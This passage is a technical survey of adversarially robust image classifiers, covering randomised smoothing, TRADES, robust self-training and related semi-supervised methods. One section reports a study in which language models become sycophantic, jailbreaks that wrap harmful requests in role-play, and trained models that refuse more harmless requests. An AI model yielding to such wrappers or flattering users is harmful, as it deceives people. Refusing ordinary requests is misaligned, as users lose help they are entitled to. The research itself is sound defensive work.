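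Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, found almost no such gain. With the same architecture and σ = 0.25, stability training certified 43.3% of images at radius 0.5, against 42.2% for augmentation, but its clean accuracy was 4.3 points lower. They tried weights from 1 to 20, so a poor choice of weight is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They also used cross-entropy rather than KL divergence as the stability term, and a different training schedule. Neither experiment tests these differences separately, so the 13-point gain may depend on training details.

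Jeong and Shin proposed a different target, the average of the network's predictions on at least two noisy copies of each image. They train the prediction on each copy to match this average. The label loss also uses noisy copies, so the network never has to do well on the clean image, which smoothing does not use. The results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 follow. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

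| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 65.7% | 22.0% | 0.525 |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 23.9% | 0.521 |
| Matching the average, weight 10 | 64.8% | 36.4% | 0.725 |
| Matching the average, weight 20 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 0.737 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 53.1% | 37.2% | 0.717 |

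At a weight of 10, the new penalty raised certified accuracy by 14 points over augmentation and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point. It also did about as well as adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, and took 8.7 hours to train (at weight 20) instead of 23.1. The gain was smaller on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 29% to 37%, while clean accuracy fell from 57% to 54%.

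The penalty cannot replace the label loss. When Jeong and Shin raised the penalty's weight to 40 on MNIST, the classifier often had the largest possible certified radius on every image, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. It was giving every image the same answer, which satisfies any smoothness penalty. The penalty needs no labels, but Jeong and Shin trained only on labelled images, so their results do not show what unlabelled data would add.

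### What unlabelled images add to certified accuracy

Carmon and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with their 500,000 unlabelled images. In the final round, they used the stability loss at σ = 0.25 instead of an attack. They compared the result with stability training on the 50,000 labelled images and with earlier methods that certify ℓ∞ robustness directly.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 |
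|---|---|---|
| Stability training with 500,000 unlabelled images | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Stability training, labelled images only | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Earlier direct method, single network | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier direct method, several networks | 64.1% | 63.6% |

The unlabelled images raised certified accuracy by 5.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.8. Results varied by about half a point across three training runs of each method, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. Other ways of increasing certified accuracy, such as a larger σ or a heavier penalty, usually lower clean accuracy.

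SVHN comes with 531,000 easier images in addition to its main training set, and these helped almost as much without labels as with them. Carmon and colleagues certified 65.0% of test images at the same ℓ∞ radius using the main set alone, 69.7% after adding the extra images without labels, and 70.0% after adding them with labels.

Applying two strong forms of augmentation to the labelled images left certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 essentially unchanged, although both raise clean accuracy in ordinary training. Replacing the pseudo-labels with the network's own current predictions gave a much smaller gain than robust self-training. Stability training was more sensitive than adversarial training to irrelevant unlabelled images.

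Training with noise takes less computation per update than adversarial training, so Carmon and colleagues could train for longer. They ran 156,000 updates of stability training in 40 hours on two graphics processors. Adversarial training on the same data took 28 hours on four processors for 39,000 updates, so stability training completed about 5.6 times as many updates per processor-hour. Certifying the finished classifier then took 19 hours on two processors.

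These certified figures date from 2019 and 2020, and later methods obtain the base classifier differently. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still calls randomised smoothing the state of the art for certifying images against ℓ2 attacks, but describes training the network from scratch as a limitation. One alternative, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an existing classifier.

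### Consistency training for language models

Training for stable answers can also help when the perturbation is text. A language model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone wraps it in a role-play scenario (a type of jailbreak). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind to respond to a prompt with this kind of added text as they would to the clean prompt.

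Irpan and colleagues' first method, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work on sycophancy. Before training, the model answers each clean prompt. They then fine-tune it for one epoch to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The answers are fixed targets, like pseudo-labels, so nobody has to write correct ones. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused in clean form but answered in wrapped form, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

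The second method, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. It penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean prompt. The penalty applies at every layer, but only to the words that both prompts share at the end, because matching all positions made training unstable. In a preliminary test on a small model, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into the model as it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while training on the activations raised it to only 64%.

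The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they tested. They trained separate versions for sycophancy and for jailbreaks.

| Test | Before training | Matching clean answers | Matching clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Correct answers without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
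| Complied with jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answered harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The effect on sycophancy was small because this model already resisted most suggestions. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and both methods raised its resistance from about 68% to 80% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions.

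Matching clean answers stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The two tests of these refusals use harmless requests that look dangerous, so they overstate how often the model would refuse ordinary users. They are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they did not test this.

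The model's own answers were not always the best targets, and another model can supply useful ones if it is not too much older. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. For jailbreaks, they used answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. The resulting model complied with more of the ClearHarm jailbreaks than the model trained on its own answers (11.2% versus 2.9%), but it also answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests (87.5% versus 73.1%).

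Both methods assume that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. If it answers a harmful request when asked directly, consistency training can teach it to answer the wrapped version too, which is why the filtering step matters. People also have to supply the wrappers. The tests by Irpan and colleagues included some types of jailbreak that were absent from training, but they did not search for new wrappers that would defeat the trained model. The 2.9% is therefore a success rate for one set of jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts to the model could succeed more often.

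## Training against strong attacks: the model's own predictions or fixed pseudo-labels

Semi-supervised methods that aim for robust accuracy replace VAT's single step with a multi-step PGD attack, which also needs no labels. They differ mainly in the target for the unlabelled images, which can be the model's own current prediction, a pseudo-label from an ordinary classifier, or both. On CIFAR-10, adding pseudo-labels works much better than using the model's own predictions alone, and the pseudo-labels still help when nearly half of them are wrong.

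### Why one attack step is not enough

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of the number of attack steps. They kept 5,000 or 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and used the remaining training images without labels. For each unlabelled image, their method uses the class to which the model currently assigns the highest probability as the label. An attack then searches within a radius of 8/255 for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of that class, and the training loss is the classification loss on the perturbed image. With a single attack step, the method is almost the same as VAT. The table shows test accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under a seven-step PGD attack.

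| Training | Clean, 5,000 labels | Robust, 5,000 labels | Clean, 10,000 labels | Robust, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, 7 steps | 60.6% | 30.5% | 73.8% | 37.5% |
| With unlabelled images, 1 step | 67.1% | 0.1% | 78.6% | 2.3% |
| With unlabelled images, 7 steps | 60.5% | 33.5% | 73.4% | 42.5% |

The one-step version had the highest clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was just as low on its own training images, so more data would not have fixed the problem. In the seven-step version, the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 3 points with 5,000 labels and by 5 points with 10,000.

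The unlabelled images had almost no effect on clean accuracy, which with 10,000 labels was still 12 points below the 85.4% of a network trained on all 50,000 labels. But the unlabelled images closed nearly all of the gap in stability. Of the test images that each network classified correctly, 57.9% withstood the attack with 10,000 labels, compared with 58.5% with all 50,000. Both results are what the bound on robust error would suggest.

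This experiment probably overstates the importance of the number of steps. The stated step size is 2/255, so a single step would cover only a quarter of the radius. The one-step version also used the weaker attack on the labelled images. Uesato and colleagues gave VAT a fairer test by adapting it to take one step of the full length ε. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, this version was about 6 points more robust than training on the labelled images alone, and replacing the single step with ten PGD steps added another 6.4 points. On SVHN, with a smaller radius of 0.01, the ten steps added only 1.6 points. The gradient's direction changes less over a short distance, which may be why one step did almost as well on SVHN.

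### TRADES is VAT's penalty with a stronger attack

The most widely used loss in this work comes from the supervised method of Zhang and colleagues, called TRADES. They had split robust error into clean error and boundary error, and TRADES has one term for each:

L(θ, x, y) = −log pθ(y | x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of D( pθ(· | x), pθ(· | x′) )

The first term trains the classifier to classify the clean image correctly. The second pushes the decision boundary away from the image. The weight β sets the balance between them, and a common value is 6.

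Like VAT's penalty, LDS, the second term is the largest KL divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, and neither uses the label y. VAT limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and estimates its direction with power iteration, whereas TRADES usually limits the ℓ∞ norm and takes ten PGD steps to find the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues trained only on labelled images, but the second term works on unlabelled images without change.

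TRADES also lets training adjust both predictions, while VAT freezes the clean one. Either choice works on labelled images. On unlabelled images, Uesato and colleagues found that when training could adjust the clean prediction, the network learned to give every class the same probability. This makes the divergence zero, but accuracy on test images stayed close to chance, even without an attack. Carmon and colleagues tried both choices and saw no difference in the results, so the collapse may depend on the training set-up, as Uesato and colleagues suspected. Freezing the clean prediction is still safer, and it takes no extra computation.

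### Attacking an image that has no label

Like VAT, a PGD attack on the divergence needs a random start and can move the image away from the decision boundary.

In the earlier logistic example, the divergence within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 has a peak of 0.034 at (0.1, 0.1) and a higher one of 0.045 at (−0.1, −0.1), towards the decision boundary. If a PGD attack starts on the side of the lower peak, taking more steps will not get it to the higher one.

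Uesato and colleagues avoid this by using the model's top class as a label during the attack. Each step reduces the margin, which is the network's raw score for that class minus its highest score for any other class. In the logistic example, this always leads to (−0.1, −0.1). The training loss is still the KL divergence, so the top class is used only in the attack. In their experiments, this attack worked better than maximising the divergence directly.

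### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues call their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), although it also uses some labelled images. It has three versions. In the version with online targets, each update runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled and unlabelled images.
2. Attack each labelled image with ten PGD steps, and compute the classification loss on the result using the true label.
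3. Compute the model's clean prediction for each unlabelled image and freeze it.
4. Attack each unlabelled image with ten PGD steps that reduce the margin of its top class.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the frozen prediction and the prediction on the attacked image.
6. Add the two losses and update the weights. The divergence has a weight of 5, multiplied by the ratio of labelled to unlabelled images in the batch.

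With fixed targets, most of the procedure is ordinary supervised training.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images alone, without attacks.
2. Use it once to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Merge the two sets and run adversarial training on all of them, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels.

The combined version, UAT++, starts with the same pseudo-labels and uses both kinds of target for every image:

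L(θ, x, ŷ) = −log pθ(ŷ | x′) + 5 · D( pθ̂(· | x), pθ(· | x′) )

Here ŷ is the true label if there is one and the pseudo-label otherwise. The attack looks for an x′ that makes the first term large. The second term uses the same x′, so no second attack is needed.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, the best supervised method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Online targets raised this to about 45%. Fixed targets did clearly better, and UAT++ did best at 54.1%. Training with the true labels of all these images gave 55.5%. On SVHN, online and fixed targets performed about equally well.

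### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues' method, robust self-training, starts the same way as UAT with fixed targets. Their main experiment used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from.

1. Train a Wide ResNet 28-10, a standard convolutional network, on the labelled images without attacks. It reached 96.0% clean accuracy.
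2. Give each of the 500,000 extra images the class that this network considers most likely.
3. Train a new network of the same design with the TRADES loss and β = 6. Each batch contains 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, and each attack takes ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within a radius of 8/255.

Because half of every batch is labelled, the 39,000 updates use each labelled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about 10 times. Each pseudo-labelled image therefore counts about a tenth as much as a labelled one, which limits the influence of mislabelled or irrelevant images. On SVHN, where the extra images all belonged to the right classes, Carmon and colleagues gave every image the same weight.

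The loss for an unlabelled image x with pseudo-label ŷ is

−log pθ(ŷ | x) + 6 · max over x′ of D( pθ(· | x), pθ(· | x′) )

The pseudo-label is the target only for the prediction on the clean image. The target for the perturbed prediction is still the model's own clean prediction, as in VAT. UAT with fixed targets instead trains the perturbed prediction to match the pseudo-label directly. In another variant, from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the ordinary classifier provides the targets for both predictions, and its full set of class probabilities replaces the model's own in the KL term.

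Robust self-training and UAT++ give similar results when both use extra images from the web. For robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues report 63.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack and 89.7% clean accuracy. For UAT++, Uesato and colleagues report 62.2% and 85.9% with a network of similar depth, and 63.7% and 86.5% with one about three times as deep. The two groups chose their extra images differently and used different batch sizes, so these figures do not show which loss is better.

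### What the pseudo-labels add

Carmon and colleagues also trained a VAT-style version, rVAT, to find out whether pseudo-labels were necessary. It drops the term −log pθ(ŷ | x) for the unlabelled images and keeps everything else, including the ten-step attack and the 500,000 images, so any difference in accuracy comes from that term. They tested the networks with a 40-step PGD attack, repeated from five random starting points and tuned against their best model.

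| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| VAT-style, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 62.5% | 89.7% |

VAT-style training gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy over the supervised model but lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Robust self-training gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy and 4.8 points of clean accuracy. The supervised model, released by Zhang and colleagues, is slightly deeper than the other two. When Carmon and colleagues retrained it at the same size as the others, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy, so the gains from unlabelled images are a little larger than the table shows.

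The retrained model reached that robust accuracy only with early stopping. Without unlabelled images, its robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while its clean accuracy kept rising. Robust self-training showed no such decline, which is direct evidence that the extra images helped stability carry over to new inputs.

The weak result for VAT-style training comes from a setting with all 50,000 labels, where the labelled images already provide much of the stability that online targets could add. Uesato and colleagues gained about 13 points from online targets when they had only 4,000 labels and used unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself.

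### Entropy minimisation makes the classifier collapse

VAT's best results on clean images had included entropy minimisation, so Carmon and colleagues tried it here. They expected it to prevent the network from giving every class the same probability. To save computation, they tuned the weight of the entropy term on a smaller network. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that the attack changed, calculated from the two accuracies.

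| Training, smaller network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Correct predictions changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 52.1% | 81.3% | 36% |
| VAT-style, entropy weight 0 | 53.6% | 81.5% | 34% |
| VAT-style, entropy weight 0.1 | 52.9% | 77.9% | 32% |
| VAT-style, entropy weight 0.6 | 43.4% | 60.0% | 28% |
| VAT-style, entropy weight 3.0 | 15.4% | 19.1% | 19% |

At a weight of 3.0, clean accuracy was only 9 points above guessing. The weight that Miyato and colleagues used for VAT would correspond to 6 in this loss.

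The predictions became more stable as they became less accurate, which we would expect if the network was moving towards giving every unlabelled image the same confident answer. That answer minimises both penalties, and only the loss on the labelled images counts against it. With VAT's weak attack, a network can distinguish the classes and still keep the smoothness penalty fairly low. A strong attack makes this much harder, so distinguishing the classes incurs a higher loss relative to the constant answer.

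The entropy term was less harmful when Carmon and colleagues used stability training, which replaces the attack with random noise. Giving the term more weight then raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

### Are the model's own predictions too inaccurate?

Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why pseudo-labels work better. Pseudo-labels may be accurate enough to teach the network the right classes directly, and a robust network may never become accurate enough on clean images to learn from its own predictions. Both reasons depend on how often the training targets are correct. The classifier that made the pseudo-labels was 96.0% accurate on clean test images, while the VAT-style network finished at 83.2%.

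This can be checked on SVHN, where digits are easier to classify and robust training therefore reduces clean accuracy less. In Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiments, at a radius of 4/255, the supervised robust network had 94.7% clean accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary classifier. If inaccurate predictions are the problem, online targets should perform nearly as well as pseudo-labels on SVHN, and Uesato and colleagues found that they did. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two groups used different radii and very different numbers of labels.

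On SVHN, accurate pseudo-labels improved robust accuracy almost as much as true labels did. Adding 531,000 pseudo-labelled images raised it from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. Only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

### When nearly half the pseudo-labels are wrong

Much worse pseudo-labels can still be useful. Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They used the first half to train the classifiers that made the pseudo-labels. They trained the robust network on the second half, using true labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the other 16,000.

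They introduced errors into the pseudo-labels in two ways. First, they trained the pseudo-labelling classifier on fewer images. Reducing the number from 20,000 to 500 raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. These errors are realistic because a weak classifier tends to confuse the same classes repeatedly. Second, they replaced up to half of the labels with random wrong classes.

Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 20% of the labels were wrong. It was still 6.3 points higher than for the best method without unlabelled images when 48% of the labels had realistic errors, and 8.0 points higher when about 50% had random errors. Random errors probably do less harm because they are spread over nine wrong classes. If half the cat pictures are randomly mislabelled, only about 6% of all cat pictures are labelled "dog" while 50% are labelled "cat", so the network can still learn the right answer.

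Ordinary training, which uses no attacks, was much more sensitive to wrong labels. When Uesato and colleagues trained this way on labels with realistic errors, clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

They explain the difference by the two parts of robust error. Training on a picture of a cat labelled "dog" teaches the network the wrong class, but it also teaches the network to give the same answer everywhere within the radius. If the network's errors under attack come mostly from instability, learning to give a stable answer helps more than learning the wrong class hurts. Still, raising the share of random label errors from almost none to 50% lowered robust accuracy by nearly 10 points.

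This experiment also makes it less likely that target accuracy explains the whole gap between VAT-style training and robust self-training. The VAT-style network misclassified about 17% of clean test images, and in the label-noise experiment, pseudo-labels with that error rate were almost as useful as far more accurate ones.

Another possible reason is that a pseudo-label stays fixed while the network changes. Robust training tends to make predictions less confident, which makes online targets less confident too, whereas a pseudo-label always gives one class all the probability. Consistent with this explanation, the networks trained by Uesato and colleagues reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on their training data with fixed targets but stayed below 80% with online targets.

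UAT++ also stayed below 80% on its training data, but it had the best test results. This suggests that the online term is useful as a regulariser, as long as the network learns the classes from something else. Robust self-training meets this condition because it trains the clean prediction to match the pseudo-label, and the perturbed prediction to match the clean one.

### Weighting every possible label

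Pseudo-labelling assigns each image to one class even when the classifier is unsure. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by attacking each unlabelled image once for every class it might belong to. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on VAT.

Their attack has no fixed radius. Instead, it subtracts a cost that grows with the distance from the original image:

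φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ · c(x′, x) ]

Here c measures the distance and γ sets how heavily it is penalised, so a lower γ allows stronger attacks. The method gives each possible class y a weight proportional to exp(κ · φ(x, y)) and trains on all the attacked versions with these weights.

The setting κ determines which classes get the most weight. Suppose an image has three possible classes with adversarial losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. With κ = −1, their weights are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, so training favours the class with the lowest loss under attack. With κ = +1, the weights are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77, so the class with the highest loss counts most. Najafi and colleagues call the first choice optimistic and the second pessimistic. When no attacks are used and κ is −∞, the method reduces to ordinary pseudo-labelling.

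There is a proven bound on error under attack that holds if a large enough share of the samples is labelled. The required share depends on how well the family of models suits the data. A pessimistic setting lowers this share, to zero in the extreme case, but weakens the bound. So trusting the model's own best guess is risky if the model is badly matched to the data.

With ten classes and 10% of the images labelled, attacking every class makes an update take up to 9.1 times as long as in the supervised version. Najafi and colleagues therefore also tried a faster version that considers only the most plausible classes for each image, and it often gave better results than the full method.

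In the experiments, the method was more robust than pseudo-labelling and supervised training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. It was also more robust than VAT on SVHN under both attacks tested. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about equal to VAT under one attack and worse under the other, but the attack under which it was worse differed between the two datasets. The pseudo-labelling baseline did not use adversarial training, so the experiments do not show whether weighting the classes is better than robust self-training.

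### Changing the attack as well as the pseudo-labels

Later work has tried to improve both the pseudo-labels and the attack. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, start from the idea that networks rely partly on fragile patterns, which help predict the class but which a small perturbation can change. They argue that an ordinary attack changes only some of these patterns, so the network can keep using the rest.

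Their method, WSCAT, therefore gives the attack a second goal. Besides changing the prediction, the attack moves the image's features (the numbers in the network's last layers before the output) away from those of other images that the network puts in the same class. It maximises

D( pθ(· | x), pθ(· | x′) ) + β · C(x′)

C(x′) = average over p of −log( exp(s(z′, zₚ)) / Σₙ exp(s(z′, zₙ)) )

In this formula, β is the weight of the new goal, not the TRADES weight. z′ denotes the features of the attacked image, and s measures how similar two sets of features are. The average covers the images p that the network currently puts in the same class as x, and the sum covers all the images in the batch. C is large when z′ resembles other classes more than its own. C uses only the network's current predictions, so it needs no labels.

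Comparing features in this way is called contrastive learning. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) had already used it to attack unlabelled images. The attack makes a network confuse one image with others, and training then moves the attacked image's features back towards those of an altered copy of the same image. The adversarial training uses no labels, and the network's robust accuracy was comparable to that of supervised methods.

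Like robust self-training, WSCAT fits the clean prediction to a pseudo-label and adds a divergence penalty under attack. Its pseudo-labels come from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that takes its targets from a running average of past weights. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Mean Teacher reached 88.0% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a classifier trained on the labelled images alone. The table shows results with these 4,000 labels and 46,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a radius of 8/255.

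| Training method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 25.4% | 59.0% |
| WSCAT, labelled images only | 30.0% | 62.8% |
| Mean Teacher, no attacks | 0.0% | 88.0% |
| Robust self-training | 42.9% | 73.2% |
| PUAT | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| WSCAT | 52.2% | 80.9% |

PUAT is an earlier semi-supervised method that uses a generative network to produce its attacks. WSCAT's robust accuracy was nearly 8 points higher than PUAT's, but its accuracy on clean images was 1 point lower. WSCAT also had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (21.9%, against 16.6% for robust self-training) and on a 100-class set of small ImageNet images (7.3% against 3.7%).

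To separate the effect of the attack from that of the pseudo-labels, Zhang, Wu and Yang also ran WSCAT with pseudo-labels from ordinary training, as in robust self-training. They summarised each result as the harmonic mean of five accuracies, one on clean data and one under each of four attacks. This mean is low if any of the five is low.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet pictures |
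|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 49.2 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| WSCAT with ordinary pseudo-labels | 54.9 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| WSCAT with Mean Teacher pseudo-labels | 59.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack accounted for 5.7 points of the improvement and the better pseudo-labels for 4.5. On the two harder datasets, the pseudo-labels contributed more than the attack. The exact form of the new goal mattered less. When Zhang, Wu and Yang replaced C with simpler contrastive losses, the CIFAR-10 score fell by only about 2 points, and the score on the ImageNet pictures hardly changed.

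The gain from better pseudo-labels seems to conflict with the label-noise experiment, where cutting the error rate from about 20% to 10% made little difference to robust accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that the harmonic mean includes clean accuracy, which wrong labels reduce more than robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier trained on only 4,000 labels also produces poor pseudo-labels, and Mean Teacher can replace it without changing the adversarial training that follows.

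## How many labels and how many unlabelled samples are needed

Training a robust classifier takes more images than training an ordinary one, but most of the extra images don't need labels. On CIFAR-10, a few thousand labels and a large unlabelled set give nearly the same robust accuracy as full supervision. With good pseudo-labels, fewer than a hundred true labels can give robust accuracy close to that of full supervision. The theory behind this rests on a very simple model, in which we can calculate how many labelled and unlabelled samples are needed.

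### The two-Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a dataset large enough for high clean accuracy is also large enough for high robust accuracy. Their model has two equally likely classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each sample x is a list of d numbers, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the class centre yμ. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size.

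A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. The best θ is μ, so learning means estimating μ. Multiplying each labelled sample by its label turns it into μ plus noise, whichever class it came from. Averaging n of these products reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

When σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled sample is very likely to give a clean error of 1% or less. Reaching the same robust error at ℓ∞ radius ε takes up to a constant times ε²√d samples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this increase is almost unavoidable, because every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50% with fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples.

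The error formulas that Carmon and colleagues give for this model explain the difference. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Then

clean error = Q(a), where a = μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖₂)

robust error ≤ Q(a − ε√d / σ)

The quantity a measures how well θ lines up with μ. Random noise in a test sample pushes some coordinates towards the wrong class and others away from it, and much of the noise cancels out. An attacker pushes every coordinate the wrong way, including those where θ is mostly estimation error. A rough estimate of μ can therefore be good enough to classify clean samples but useless under attack.

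The lower bound holds because, with so much noise, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate of μ from n samples is close to zero. If all these estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them from every sample of class +1 and add them to every sample of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data, so no classifier learned from that data can do better than guessing.

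### Why pseudo-labels close the gap

Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training needs many samples but few labels. They set σ² = √(n₀d), where n₀ is the number of labels that gives moderate clean accuracy. The procedure averages the labelled samples to get a first classifier, uses it to pseudo-label ñ unlabelled samples, and averages those in the same way. The result is

θ = γμ + average of ỹᵢzᵢ

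where zᵢ is the noise in unlabelled sample i, ỹᵢ is its pseudo-label, and γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones.

Each correct pseudo-label contributes μ to the average and each wrong one contributes −μ. If 84% are correct, γ is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, so the average keeps about two-thirds of the signal. Adding more samples does not reduce this fraction.

A pseudo-label depends on the noise in its sample only along the direction of the first classifier. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label, so it averages out as samples are added, just as it would with true labels. As ñ grows, θ therefore turns towards μ. The length of θ doesn't matter, because the classifier uses only the sign of θᵀx.

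Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result with one labelled sample and at least a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones. The labelled sample only has to make the first classifier better than chance. Their result is for much cleaner data, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32, whereas Carmon and colleagues' formula gives d^(1/4) when n₀ is 1.

### An example with the published constants

Take ε = 0.3, d = 10⁹ and n₀ = 10. Then σ is about 316, and the factor that controls the gap is

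ε²√(d/n₀) = 0.09 × 10,000 = 900

The theorems of Carmon and colleagues give the following.

| Training data | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled samples | n₀ | Clean error at most 33% |
| 54 labelled samples or fewer | 10 × 900 / (8 log 10⁹) | Robust error of about 50% for any learner |
| 36,000 labelled samples | 10 × 4 × 900 | Robust error at most 0.1% |
| 10 labelled and 2.59 million unlabelled samples | 10 × 288 × 900 | Robust error at most 0.1% |

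Self-training needs 10 labels instead of 36,000, but the theorem requires 72 times as many samples. The guarantees in every row except the second also require the factor of 900 to exceed a constant that Carmon and colleagues prove exists but do not calculate.

We can check the example by putting its numbers into the error formulas. For such a large d, a is very close to

1 / √( √(n₀/d) + n₀ / (γ²n) )

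where n is the number of samples averaged and γ is 1 for true labels. Ten labels give a ≈ 1 and a clean error of 16%. The attack subtracts up to ε√d/σ = 30, so a robust error of 0.1% requires a to be about 33. That takes roughly 12,300 labelled samples, or 26,400 with pseudo-labels that are 84% correct.

In this example, pseudo-labels roughly double the number of samples needed. The factor of 72 is so large because the proof assumes only that γ is at least 1/6, meaning that at least 58% of the pseudo-labels are correct. This assumption multiplies the requirement by 36, and a loose bound on the noise doubles the result.

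By the same formula, wrong pseudo-labels increase the number of samples needed, which grows as 1/γ². Compared with perfect pseudo-labels, training needs 1.2 times as many samples when 96% are correct and 25 times as many when only 60% are. In this model, enough unlabelled data can make up for a poor first classifier, as long as that classifier does better than chance.

### How far the theory applies to images

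In the Gaussian model, any classifier with high enough clean accuracy is also robust, so self-training works without simulating an attack. But neural networks trained with ordinary self-training had high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The Gaussian model can explain why more samples help and why few of them need labels, but not how to train a neural network on them.

The theorems also require data with far more dimensions than small images have. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor of 900 falls to 1.6 at the same ε and n₀. The model therefore cannot predict how many images CIFAR-10 requires.

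Whether robust accuracy needs more samples than clean accuracy depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more samples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate back to +1 or −1, this removes small perturbations, and robust accuracy takes no more samples than clean accuracy. MNIST is similar, because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Adding a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise treats the number of samples needed for robustness as a property of the data distribution.

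In the Gaussian model, unlabelled data can help even without self-training. Zhai and colleagues showed this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the samples vary most. Carmon and colleagues showed that their guarantees for self-training also hold when one class is more common than the other, but left open whether enough unlabelled data would close every such gap. Najafi and colleagues proved a bound that covers more general models but requires a minimum share of labelled samples.

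### Extra images with and without labels

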